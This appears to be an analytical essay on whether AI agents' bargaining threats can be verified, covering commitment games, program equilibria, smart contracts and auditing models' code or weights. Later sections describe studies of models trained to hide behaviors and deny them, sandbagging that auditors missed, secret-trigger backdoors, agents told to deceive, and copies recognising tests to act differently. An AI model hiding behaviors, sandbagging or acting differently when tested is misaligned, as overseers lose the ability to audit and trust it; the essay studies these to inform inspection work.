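*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), by contrast, tries to hold credibility constant. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent is made to care about, so that opponents will threaten it instead of what the agent's owner values. To test whether models can be given such goals, the researchers needed many different threats. They had some written subtly and others aggressively, with an instruction not to change how credible or severe each threat was. This suits their purpose, which is to find out whether an agent treats a surrogate threat like a real one, but it means that the versions differ in tone and not in whether anyone could back down.

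Payne cites survey experiments on people by Schwartz and Horowitz that support their argument about automated nuclear threats. These experiments were somewhat similar to *GT-HarmBench* in that participants responded to a description of an automated system and did not have to establish for themselves that it was automatic.

A prompt can tell a language model that it must carry out its threat, but the model still chooses an action when the moment comes, and may choose differently if its opponent offers a good enough reason. To study irrevocable commitment, experimenters have to take that choice away from the agent, as Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer did with programmed bargainers and Chlaß and Miettinen did with software that blocked unwelcome splits. They could then give one group of opponents only the agent's word, let another group examine the mechanism that enforces the commitment, and compare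 how often each group challenged a real commitment.

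## How accurate must inspection be?

An opponent that examined the mechanism behind a commitment would sometimes misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a small chance of such an error could remove the whole advantage of committing first.

### Why a small error can matter so much

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a game very similar to Bagwell's example. Two players act as rival firms. The leader chooses an aggressive or a moderate level of output and cannot change it afterward. The follower then yields or resists. The table gives their payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

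| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best to yield to an aggressive leader and resist a moderate one. The leader earns more by being moderate, whatever the follower does. So if the follower cannot see his choice, he chooses to be moderate, she resists, and he gets 3.20. If she can see it, he does better to commit to the aggressive output, because she then yields and he gets 4.80.

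Now suppose that she sees only a signal of his choice, and that the signal is right 99 percent of the time. If she is sure that he has been aggressive, she treats a signal of moderation as an error and yields anyway. He can then earn 6.40 by being moderate, so he has a reason not to be aggressive. If she is sure that he has been moderate, she treats a signal of aggression as an error and resists, so he gains nothing by being aggressive. Only the belief that he is moderate matches what he would do, so the outcome is the same as it would be with no signal.

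This argument does not depend on the 99 percent figure. A signal that was wrong only once in a million times would lead to the same result, because a follower who is already certain would ignore it.

The argument assumes a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning that the players don't randomise. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this assumption is crucial, because Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to full commitment when errors are rare.

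In Huck and Müller's version, if the signal is 99 percent accurate, the leader in this equilibrium is aggressive 99 percent of the time. A signal of moderation is then equally likely to come from a moderate leader read correctly or an aggressive one misread, since each has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99. The follower who sees this signal is therefore indifferent between yielding and not yielding, and she yields 49 percent of the time. That rate makes the leader indifferent between aggression and moderation, and he earns 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

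| Accuracy of signal | How often the leader is aggressive | How often the follower yields after a signal of moderation | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 4.80 |
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.78 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.60 |
| 75% | 75% | 0% | 4.00 |

Below 75 percent, this equilibrium disappears and the leader is back to 3.20. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, solved Bagwell's original example by computer and found the same threshold. On this view, accuracy matters a good deal but doesn't have to be perfect.

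When the signal is 99 percent accurate, both equilibria exist, along with a third in which the leader is almost always moderate. In van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, they choose the one with high commitment. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, studied players who learn or evolve and found less support for that outcome. Only one of the processes they studied always leads to high commitment. Typically, the players end up with no commitment, even when errors are vanishingly rare.

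A high-commitment equilibrium also does not always exist. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that at least one outcome of the error-free game survives small errors for any number of players, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs. But *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* identifies a class of games in which this can fail, because the value of a commitment depends on prices that other players choose from a continuous range.

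### Paying to look

Inspection might be perfectly accurate but cost something. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, consider two groups that spend money to influence a decision, such as the passage of a law. One spends first, and the other can pay a fee to find out how much. In equilibrium, the second group can work out what the first has spent, so it won't pay to be told. The first group then knows that its spending will not influence its rival, so it loses the advantage of going first, however small the fee is. It can't restore that advantage by randomising here, because one level of spending is always strictly better for it than the others.

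The result is different if the fee buys information that nobody could have worked out. Morgan and Várdy compare this to a long jumper who can see how far her rival has jumped. The distance depends partly on luck, so learning it is worth a small fee even if she knows exactly how hard her rival tried. In this case, the whole advantage of going first survives if the fee is low enough.

Morgan and Várdy found in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that a small cost of looking at the leader's move removes the value of commitment in many standard models of competition between firms. They also found that the value returns if players are not fully rational, for example if they sometimes make mistakes. A follower who can't be sure the leader has chosen correctly has a reason to check.

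Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, turn this into a general objection. The results of Bagwell and of Morgan and Várdy require a follower who, before she looks, is certain what the leader has done. In practice she will nearly always have some doubt about his preferences, beliefs or rationality. Looking is then worth something to her, which gives him a reason to commit.

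Their example also shows that commitment can work when some followers can't see it. The leader knows only the probability that the follower can see his choice. If that probability is at least three-quarters, there is an equilibrium in which he always commits, and even followers who can't see the commitment give way, because they correctly expect it. If it is two-thirds or less, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is one in which he doesn't commit.

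This objection applies strongly to the database example. The target doesn't know whether it faces a committed agent or a bluffer, and it can't infer which from the equilibrium, so even imperfect evidence would be worth having.

### What players do with unreliable signals

Huck and Müller ran their game at Humboldt University in Berlin with 120 economics students, 40 in each of three treatments. The signal was right 100 percent of the time in one treatment, 99 percent in another and 90 percent in the third. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and faced a new opponent each round. In the two treatments with errors, the leader wrote his choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. He then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the correct choice on the outside. The follower decided before she could open the envelope.

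The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each treatment chose the aggressive output.

| Round | Signal always right | Right 99% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

The numbers in the last two columns rose over the rounds. They would have fallen toward zero if people had played Bagwell's equilibrium. By the fifth round, 19 in 20 leaders committed when the signal was 99 percent accurate, more than with a perfect signal. Huck and Müller think that students with the perfect signal understood the game after two rounds, got bored and tried something different. They mention a concern for fairness as another possibility.

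Since behavior in the 90 percent treatment was still changing when it ended, the researchers ran another session with 22 new students and ten rounds. Only 3 of the 11 leaders committed in the first round, but 9 did in each of the last three. The same two leaders did not commit in any of those three rounds, and they said they found the moderate choice less risky.

Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's actual choice. Across the sessions with errors, they resisted after a signal of aggression in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they always resist. They also mostly believed signals of moderation. The table of results implies that they yielded after about one such signal in seven, while in the equilibrium favored by van Damme and Hurkens they would yield between three-eighths and half of the time. Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players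 may have reached that equilibrium, but they had few observations of followers who saw a signal of moderation. A simpler account, in which followers believe what they see and leaders learn that they do, fits the data equally well. Against such followers, a leader gains from commitment whenever the signal is more than 75 percent accurate.

The early rounds are less reassuring. With 10 percent errors, only 10 of the 31 leaders in the two sessions committed in the first round, and leaders needed practice to learn that commitment worked. An agent that binds itself irrevocably in a dispute unlike any it has had before is more like a leader in the first round than one in the last.

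### Adding inspection to the bluffing game

The follower in Huck and Müller's game wants to know what the leader has done, whereas the target in the bluffing game wants to know whether the agent threatening it can back down. In the bluffing game, one agent in ten is committed, and a bluffer gains 40 if the target pays and loses 20 if the target refuses. Without inspection, 6.7 percent of encounters end in breakdown.

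Suppose now that targets inspect every agent that threatens them. Inspection exposes a share d of bluffers and never mistakes a committed agent for a bluffer. Targets refuse exposed bluffers, which lose 20, just as they would if a target called their bluff. Any other threat passes inspection but may still be a bluff.

A bluffer still breaks even if targets refuse it two-thirds of the time. Exposure accounts for a share d of these refusals. The rest come from targets that call threats that have passed inspection. If c is the share of passing threats that targets call, then

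d + (1 − d)c = 2/3

When inspection exposes half of bluffers, c is 1/3. All committed agents pass inspection, so targets call a third of their threats, and the breakdown rate falls to 0.1 × 1/3, or 3.3 percent. When inspection exposes two-thirds of bluffers, c is zero. Above that level, a bluffer would lose on average even if targets paid every threat that passed, so nobody bluffs. Targets then pay because every threat is real, and breakdown stops.

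| Share of bluffers that inspection exposes | Bluffers per 100 agents | Share of passing threats that targets call | Breakdowns per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 67% | 6.7 |
| 25% | 20 | 56% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 30 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 37.5 | 17% | 1.7 |
| More than 67% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Better inspection increases the number of bluffers until it suddenly eliminates them. Targets will sometimes pay and sometimes call threats that pass inspection only if 40 percent of those threats are real. Ten committed agents pass, so 15 bluffers must also pass, and if inspection exposes half of all bluffers, 30 must try. Breakdown meanwhile falls by half, but an observer who judged inspection by counting bluffs would think it was failing.

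Committed agents gain 6.7 on average, instead of losing 26.7, if inspection exposes half of bluffers. They gain the full 40 once it exposes more than two-thirds.

The share of bluffers that inspection must expose equals the gain from a successful bluff divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a failed one. Here the gain is 40 and the loss is 20, so the threshold is two-thirds. If the loss were 60, exposing 40 percent of bluffers would be enough.

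### If exposure costs a bluffer nothing

An exposed bluffer may be able to walk away and try another target. Suppose that a bluffer loses nothing when inspection exposes it or when a target calls it. Inspection can't then deter anyone from bluffing, and can only filter out the bluffs. If all 90 uncommitted agents bluff, a share 1 − d of them pass. Targets pay passing threats only if there are no more than 15 of these bluffers for the 10 committed agents, so

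90(1 − d) ≤ 15

which requires d to be at least 5/6. Until inspection exposes more than five-sixths of bluffers, targets refuse every threat, and all the committed agents end up in conflict. Breakdown stays at 10 percent throughout, with no gradual improvement, and then drops to zero.

If a bluffer loses nothing when inspection exposes it but still loses 20 when a target calls its bluff, breakdown stays at 6.7 percent up to the same threshold. Exposure no longer helps discourage bluffing, so targets must keep calling two-thirds of the threats that pass inspection.

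The filtering threshold also depends heavily on how rare committed agents are. If only one agent in a hundred is committed, targets can tolerate at most 1.5 of the 99 bluffers passing inspection, so inspection has to expose about 98.5 percent of them. The two-thirds threshold does not change with the rarity of commitment, because it depends only on what the bluffer stands to gain and lose. Ensuring that exposed bluffers lose something can therefore help more than a large improvement in accuracy.

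An inspection fee creates the problem that Morgan and Várdy describe. Suppose inspection is perfectly accurate and costs the target 1. If every target inspected, nobody would bluff, so each target could save the fee by paying without inspecting, but if no target inspected, bluffing would return. In equilibrium, targets inspect two-thirds of threats and pay the rest without inspecting, and about one agent in 400 bluffs. Targets never refuse a real threat, so there is no breakdown. The same holds for any fee below 24, although a higher fee means more bluffers. The fee does much less harm here than in Morgan and Várdy's contest, because the agents randomise and the target never knows what an inspection would find.

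### When inspection accuses a committed agent

So far we have assumed that inspectors' only mistake is to let some bluffers pass. They might also wrongly judge that a committed agent could back down, perhaps by mistaking a disabled off switch for a working one. Suppose inspectors expose 90 percent of bluffers but also flag 10 percent of committed agents as bluffers.

Inspection can no longer prevent every breakdown. If nobody bluffed, every threat would be real, even those that inspection flagged. Targets that understood this would pay flagged threats too, because they would lose 100 by refusing a real one. But if targets always paid, every uncommitted agent would bluff. So some agents must bluff, and targets must sometimes refuse flagged threats, a few of which are real.

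The numbers follow from the same conditions as before. Out of every 100 agents, inspection wrongly flags one committed agent. Targets are indifferent between paying and refusing flagged threats only if 40 percent of them are real, so there must be 1.5 flagged bluffers, or about 1.7 bluffers in all. Bluffing breaks even only if targets refuse bluffers two-thirds of the time. Since inspection flags only 90 percent of bluffers, targets refuse 0.667 / 0.9, or 74 percent, of flagged threats and pay all other threats. The one wrongly flagged agent ends up in conflict 74 percent of the time, so breakdown occurs in 0.74 percent of encounters.

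| Accuracy for both kinds of agent | Bluffers per 100 agents | Share of flagged threats that are real | Share of flagged threats that targets refuse | Breakdowns per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.4 | 40% | 95% | 2.9 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 40% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 40% | 74% | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.15 | 40% | 67% | 0.07 |

However accurate the inspection is, two in five of the agents it flags as bluffers are committed. Greater accuracy means that fewer committed agents are wrongly flagged, but it also deters bluffers, so the share stays the same. Bagwell's logic applies here too, because if a target were certain that nobody would bluff, it would ignore the inspection, and bluffing would be safe. For the same reason, half of all signals of moderation are wrong in the high-commitment equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game. As in that game, the damage shrinks toward zero as errors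 become rarer.

Wrongly flagging committed agents can do much more harm than missing bluffers. An inspection that exposes 70 percent of bluffers and wrongly flags 1 percent of committed agents leaves about 0.1 breakdowns per 100 encounters. One that exposes 99 percent of bluffers but wrongly flags 10 percent of committed agents leaves about 0.67. Once inspection exposes more than two-thirds of bluffers, a developer who wants to prevent conflict should worry mainly about wrongly flagging committed agents.

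Targets might simply believe the inspection, as most of Huck and Müller's followers believed the signal. They would then refuse every threat flagged as a bluff. With 90 percent accuracy, nobody would bluff, so every threat they refused would be real, and breakdown would rise from 0.74 to 1 percent of encounters.

### If agents choose whether to commit

The bluffing game assumes that a fixed share of agents, one in ten, is committed. In Bagwell's model, the leader chooses whether to commit. If agents can choose too, the outcome without commitment becomes possible again. Suppose targets are convinced that no agent binds itself. They then take any agent that passes inspection for an undetected bluffer, so they refuse. An agent that bound itself would have to carry out its threat and lose 60, so no agent binds itself, and the targets' belief is correct. Only an inspection that no bluffer could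 pass would rule this out.

A few agents with the power to commit are not always enough to prevent this. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) gives an example. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Fighting a rival loses the store money, so it pays only if it keeps later rivals out. Earlier work had shown that if a few stores were simply disposed to fight, rivals would stay out of all but the last few towns. Adolph and Wolfstetter assume instead that a few stores can irrevocably bind themselves to a plan for every town, and that rivals see a nearly perfect signal of the plan.

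An ordinary store can and does announce the same plan at no cost, so the announcement doesn't help rivals tell the two kinds of store apart. Rivals also learn nothing from it about which plan a store that can bind itself would choose, because they already know that in equilibrium. In the last town where the plan requires a fight, an ordinary store would not fight, since it has no later rival to impress, and bound stores are too rare to deter a rival by themselves. The rival therefore enters, and a bound store would have done better to leave that fight out of its plan. The same reasoning removes each earlier fight, back to the first town, so every rival enters and no store fights.

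Adolph and Wolfstetter do not allow stores to commit to random plans, and they acknowledge that allowing this might produce other equilibria. Their result also depends on what rivals can see. Rivals receive a signal of the store's plan with almost no error, but they learn nothing from it about whether the store could depart from that plan.

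## Would reading an AI's code or weights reveal whether it can back down?

An opponent that reads an AI agent's code may be in the same position as the chain store's rivals. The code is a plan, and whether that plan is binding depends partly on facts outside the code.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to choose their action, and each program can read the other before choosing. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 1.

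Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The comparison is purely textual, so such a program defects against one that does exactly the same thing but has different formatting, even a single extra space (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine two communities that write slightly different versions and then defect against each other. If the programs punished mismatches by erasing databases, two firms with the same intentions could destroy each other's data, even though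 both programs were readable.

Tennenholtz also proves that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the database example, these outcomes include every payment from nothing to $400,000, because the target's firm can do no worse than lose the database and the claimant can always choose not to erase it. Readable programs could therefore remove any doubt about a threat and still leave open how much the claimant will demand.

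Later work makes cooperation depend on what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it, and one method uses proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program called DupocBot, which searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and others had already shown that two copies cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each has to prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. The method requires proving things about the opponent, which Cooper and colleagues warn may be difficult or impossible with a large neural network.

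The other method is to run the opponent. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever its opponent does against it. It can learn what the opponent does by simulating it, and the opponent may simulate the program in turn. This chain of simulations ends when one program cooperates outright, without simulating the other. If the chance of that is 5 percent, two such programs run 19 simulations on average before one cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain then copies it. An opponent that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate and get 3.

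With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they stop together. They also show that two programs that behave the same way are treated the same way, even if their code differs.

Programs may not need full information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues also consider partial transparency, in which a program receives only probabilities about which program its opponent has submitted. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

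All of this work assumes that a player cannot withdraw or edit a program after submitting it, and that every player knows this. Outside the theory, a target has to find out whether a program can still be withdrawn or edited.

### A readable threat with a way out

Suppose that the claimant shows the target the program behind its midnight process:

```
if a message signed with the operator's key arrives:
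    replace this program with the one in the message

at midnight:
    if the payment account holds less than $100,000:
        erase the database
```

The target can read in the program what will happen at midnight, and can see that no line compares the benefit of erasing the database with the harm to the claimant's firm. The target can also see that the operator can call off the erasure by replacing the program, which requires a secret number called a signing key. The program contains only the matching public number, which is enough to check a signature but not to produce one, so reading the program doesn't reveal who has the key.

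| Who has the key | Can anyone withdraw the threat? |
|---|---|
| The claimant's firm | Yes, so the claimant may be bluffing |
| A third party | Yes, if someone persuades the third party |
| Three directors, any two of whom can sign | Yes, if two of them agree before midnight |
| Nobody, because the firm destroyed every copy | No |

The program's text can be the same in all four cases. In Duclaux and colleagues' terms, the target would have the same beliefs in each case, and studying the code for longer would not change them. The firm could easily prove that it had the key by signing a message the target chose. To prove that it did not have the key, it would have to show that no backup or employee had a copy.

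To be believed, a claimant should therefore delete the replacement clause instead of destroying the key. If it destroys the key but leaves the clause in, a careful target may refuse to pay because it thinks the claimant can still back down. This error, in which an inspection wrongly flags a committed agent as a bluffer, did the most harm in the bluffing game. But deleting the clause also removes the firm's only way to correct a mistake. If the target paid into the wrong account, for example, nobody could stop the erasure.

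The shorter program would still leave the claimant a way out. Because it checks only the account's balance, the claimant's firm could deposit $100,000 of its own before midnight and withdraw it the next morning. A target that missed this would think the threat was irrevocable. To prevent this, the program would have to check that the money came from the target's firm. In general, a reader has to find every event that would prevent the erasure and work out whether the claimant could cause it. The reader must also know that this is the program actually running, which can't be learned from the text alone.

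### What no checker can decide

No tool could correctly tell a target, for every possible program, whether that program would ever back down. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the tool on the program's own text and then did the opposite of what the tool predicted. The program would carry out its threat if the tool predicted that it would back down, and would back down otherwise, so the tool would be wrong either way. This requires a program that can obtain its own text. Such programs are well known, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls them by their usual name, quines.

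Rice's theorem extends this limit to almost any question about what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. Cooper and colleagues ran into it when they wanted to know whether an opponent's output depended on its private random numbers, which no method can decide in general. Their program instead checks whether the opponent reads those numbers at all. This test is stricter than necessary, because a program might read a number and then ignore it, but any program that passes is certain not to depend on them.

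A target could use the same approach and accept only programs that receive no messages and contain no means of replacing themselves. It would not have to solve the general problem, but it would reject some real commitments.

The theorem matters less for a threat with a deadline. A process that has to act by midnight can take only a limited number of steps, so in principle someone could try every possible input, though in practice there may be far too many. If a program backs down when it receives a particular password of 256 binary digits, there are about 10^77 passwords to try. A reader would notice the password check at once in a five-line program, but a bluffer could hide it among a million lines. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to verify general programs written by a hostile author by formal proof.

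However, a committed agent, unlike a hostile author, wants the target to understand its program, so it can choose a simple one and supply a proof that only payment will stop the erasure. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it is hard. Tennenholtz's programs always finish because they contain no loops. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so readers do not have to take the proofs on trust.

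The target could then treat any program that came without a valid proof as a bluff. It would sometimes be wrong, just as DupocBot defects against a cooperative program if the proof it needs is too long. A proof also covers only the program, so for the claimant's original code, it could establish that nobody without the key can stop the erasure, but not that nobody has the key.

### Smart contracts that can change

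People already make commitments with smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read a contract's code, and normally nobody can change it. A smart contract could hold the deposit from the bluffing game and keep the money if the agent failed to carry out its threat. Unlike in Schelling's house sale, there would be no third party to persuade, but the contract would need reliable information about what the agent had done.

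Developers often want to correct errors later, so many use a proxy, a contract that passes each request to a second contract containing the rules. If the proxy's owner can change which contract it points to, the owner can replace all the rules without altering the proxy's own code. A reader who checked only that the code at the original address was unchanged would miss the change. Some proxies always point to the same contract, so nobody can upgrade them this way.

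Estimates of how common proxies are depend on what researchers count. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) found that 14.2 percent of the 50 million contracts on the Ethereum blockchain as of September 2022 were proxies, including those that nobody can upgrade. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) counted upgradeable proxies separately and put them at 3 percent of 44 million contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that 6.4 percent of 692,369 Ethereum contracts with published source code were proxies.

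*Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) found 43,650 upgradeable contracts that used proxies, after excluding those that other contracts had mass-produced. Together they held more than 736,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, so they may matter more than one would expect from their number. Some designs add an intermediate contract so that one change can alter many contracts at once. A reader then has to follow two links to find the rules and know who controls each link.

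*Proxion* (2024) found that 51,925 of about 19.6 million proxies had switched to a new set of rules, while the other 99.7 percent never had. This record is weak evidence that a particular contract is fixed. Many proxies follow a minimal design with no variables or functions of their own, so they have nowhere to store a new address. Others may have owners who could upgrade them but never have. Both kinds have the same history, just as a claimant whose threats have always worked has never had to show whether it can back down. The code can settle part of the question, because it shows whether there is an upgrade function and which account may use it, but who holds the key to that account is usually private.

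### Language models as readers

Programs have been poor at reading one another's code. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models are much better at reading other programs' code.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names so that the models couldn't rely on descriptive names. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84.2 percent of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that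 used random numbers were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better than o4-mini.

If a model could judge commitment with 88 percent accuracy, with equal error rates for committed agents and bluffers, breakdowns in the bluffing game would fall from 6.7 to about 0.9 per 100 encounters. But the models in this test had the easier task of predicting what a program would do against one known opponent, and the researchers could find the correct answer by running the program. A target needs to know whether any message from anyone could make the program back down. Whoever wrote the 239 programs also had no reason to mislead a reader about that.

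Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote a new program after seeing their opponent's program from the previous round. The researchers told some to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it would help. Another model judged which programs were feints, meaning that they were designed mainly to mislead the opponent. Only the agents told to deceive used feints much, and they did not do much better than their opponents.

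The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that, because the agents came to rely on what had happened in earlier rounds. Relying on past rounds would be risky with a committed agent, whose record may contain no refusals. The agents could also replace their programs between rounds, so an opponent could abandon the code that an agent had studied while writing its own.

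Glass replaces code with ordinary language. Each strategy in his game is a short document that a language model applies. One player has a sum of money and can share it equally or keep it all, and the decision can depend on the other player's document. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings of nine strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same pairings and agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal. The models may share the same misreadings, so their agreement does not prove that they are accurate.

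Glass thinks language models replace one problem with another. A program that relies on proofs fails to recognize a harmless opponent if it can't prove anything about it. A language model can recognize the same strategy in different words but will sometimes misread it. Safety filters may also stop a model from reading the text at all. In eight rounds, filters on Claude Fable 5 flagged harmless strategy text as a cybersecurity risk, and an older model took over. A document that actually described how to erase a database might well set off such a filter.

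A plain-language strategy binds the player in this game only because the judge applies it and the player cannot do anything else. If the claimant's agent showed the target a document with the words "I never back down" and then made its own decision at midnight, the target could not establish that the agent was committed, even by understanding the document perfectly.

### Reading weights

A language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The code that uses them is comparatively short and may be identical for a committed agent and a bluffer. The weights contain no explicit statement of what the model will do if the target refuses. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) doubt that separately trained agents could understand commitments implicit in each other's weights unless their developers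 coordinated.

The weights are also only part of the agent. Its behavior also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, and further training can change the weights. In *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained some models on 40,000 documents describing the odd behavior of a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. The models behaved the same way when their instructions told them that they were PRISM-4. The training required only a small set of additional weights. Anyone who can train an agent like this can give it a different disposition, so access to training serves the same purpose as the key in the claimant's program.

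AuditBench measures how well an auditor can discover what training has put into a model. The researchers gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to implant each behavior and two to train the model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each one. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had an additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right.

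The table shows some of the results. The last column roughly illustrates how they would affect the bluffing game if an audit exposed bluffers at the same rate, never flagged a committed agent as a bluffer, and left an exposed bluffer as badly off as one whose bluff was called.

| Audit | Success rate | Breakdowns per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | 6.7 |
| Hardest models, average of all configurations | 22.2% | 5.7 |
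| All models, chat only | 35.5% | 4.8 |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 2.1 |
| Easiest models, best tool | 86.6% | 0 |

The best tool used only the audited model's output. It had another model write the beginnings of many different texts, had the audited model continue them outside the usual chat format, and passed the results to the investigator. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did less well, raising the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

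Looking inside the models did help in some cases. Some models expressed skepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the investigator identified this behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks down the model's activity into recognizable features. The tool helped because it picked up features related to regulation and the investigator followed them up. In other cases, the investigator had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

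Results from other studies are also mixed. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to conceal a keyword, an instruction or the user's gender, and found that many techniques substantially improved an auditor's chances of uncovering the secret. But Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Taylor and others in which auditors who could only question the models could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

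No one in these studies was looking for a commitment, and a target's task would differ from theirs in two ways. A target would know what to look for, while the AuditBench investigator had to work out what kind of behavior might be hidden. This should help a great deal, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than checking it. But while finding one situation in which the model backs down is enough to expose a bluffer, failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none, so an audit is better suited to exposing bluffers than to confirming commitments.

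The success rates may also overstate the auditor's ability. The target needs a single verdict rather than ten guesses. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one, the equivalent of mistaking a committed agent for a bluffer. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviors implanted by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more gradually. However, a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do considerably better.

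Better tools would still leave some doubt. Cryptographers have proved that someone who trains a model can plant a behavior that appears only in response to a secret trigger and that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. For some kinds of model, examining the weights will not reveal it either. These results rely on standard assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve quickly. A bluffer could use such a trigger to make an apparently committed AI back down.

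### Testing a copy

A target could run a copy of the agent in a simulated dispute, refuse its demand and see what it does, instead of reading its code or weights. A bluffer that mistook the simulation for the real dispute would reveal its bluff by backing down. The copy would need the original's instructions, memory and tools as well as its weights, and handing these over could expose secrets that the claimant would want to release only under agreed conditions.

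Repeated tests could provide strong evidence about ordinary situations. An agent that backed down 3 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of carrying out its threat in all 100 of 100 tests. The target in the database example needs much less certainty, because it does better to pay whenever the chance of a real commitment is above 25 percent.

But the copy may realize that it is in a test. DiGiovanni and Clifton designed their programs so that none can tell how deep it is in a chain of simulations, because a program that knew could cooperate in every simulation and defect when its choice counted. Cooper and colleagues' programs also can't tell when they are in a simulation. If the test is of a threat, a bluffer's copy could recognize it and erase the imitation database, since the copy loses nothing by doing so. A committed agent's copy would erase the database too, so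 the target would learn nothing from the test.

In the bluffing game, inspection ends breakdown if it exposes more than two-thirds of bluffers. A single test is therefore enough only if bluffers recognize it less than a third of the time. Several tests could be enough even if bluffers recognize each one more often. If they recognize each test 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 22 percent of them will get through three. But if the same clue gives away every test, 60 percent will get through no matter how many tests the target runs.

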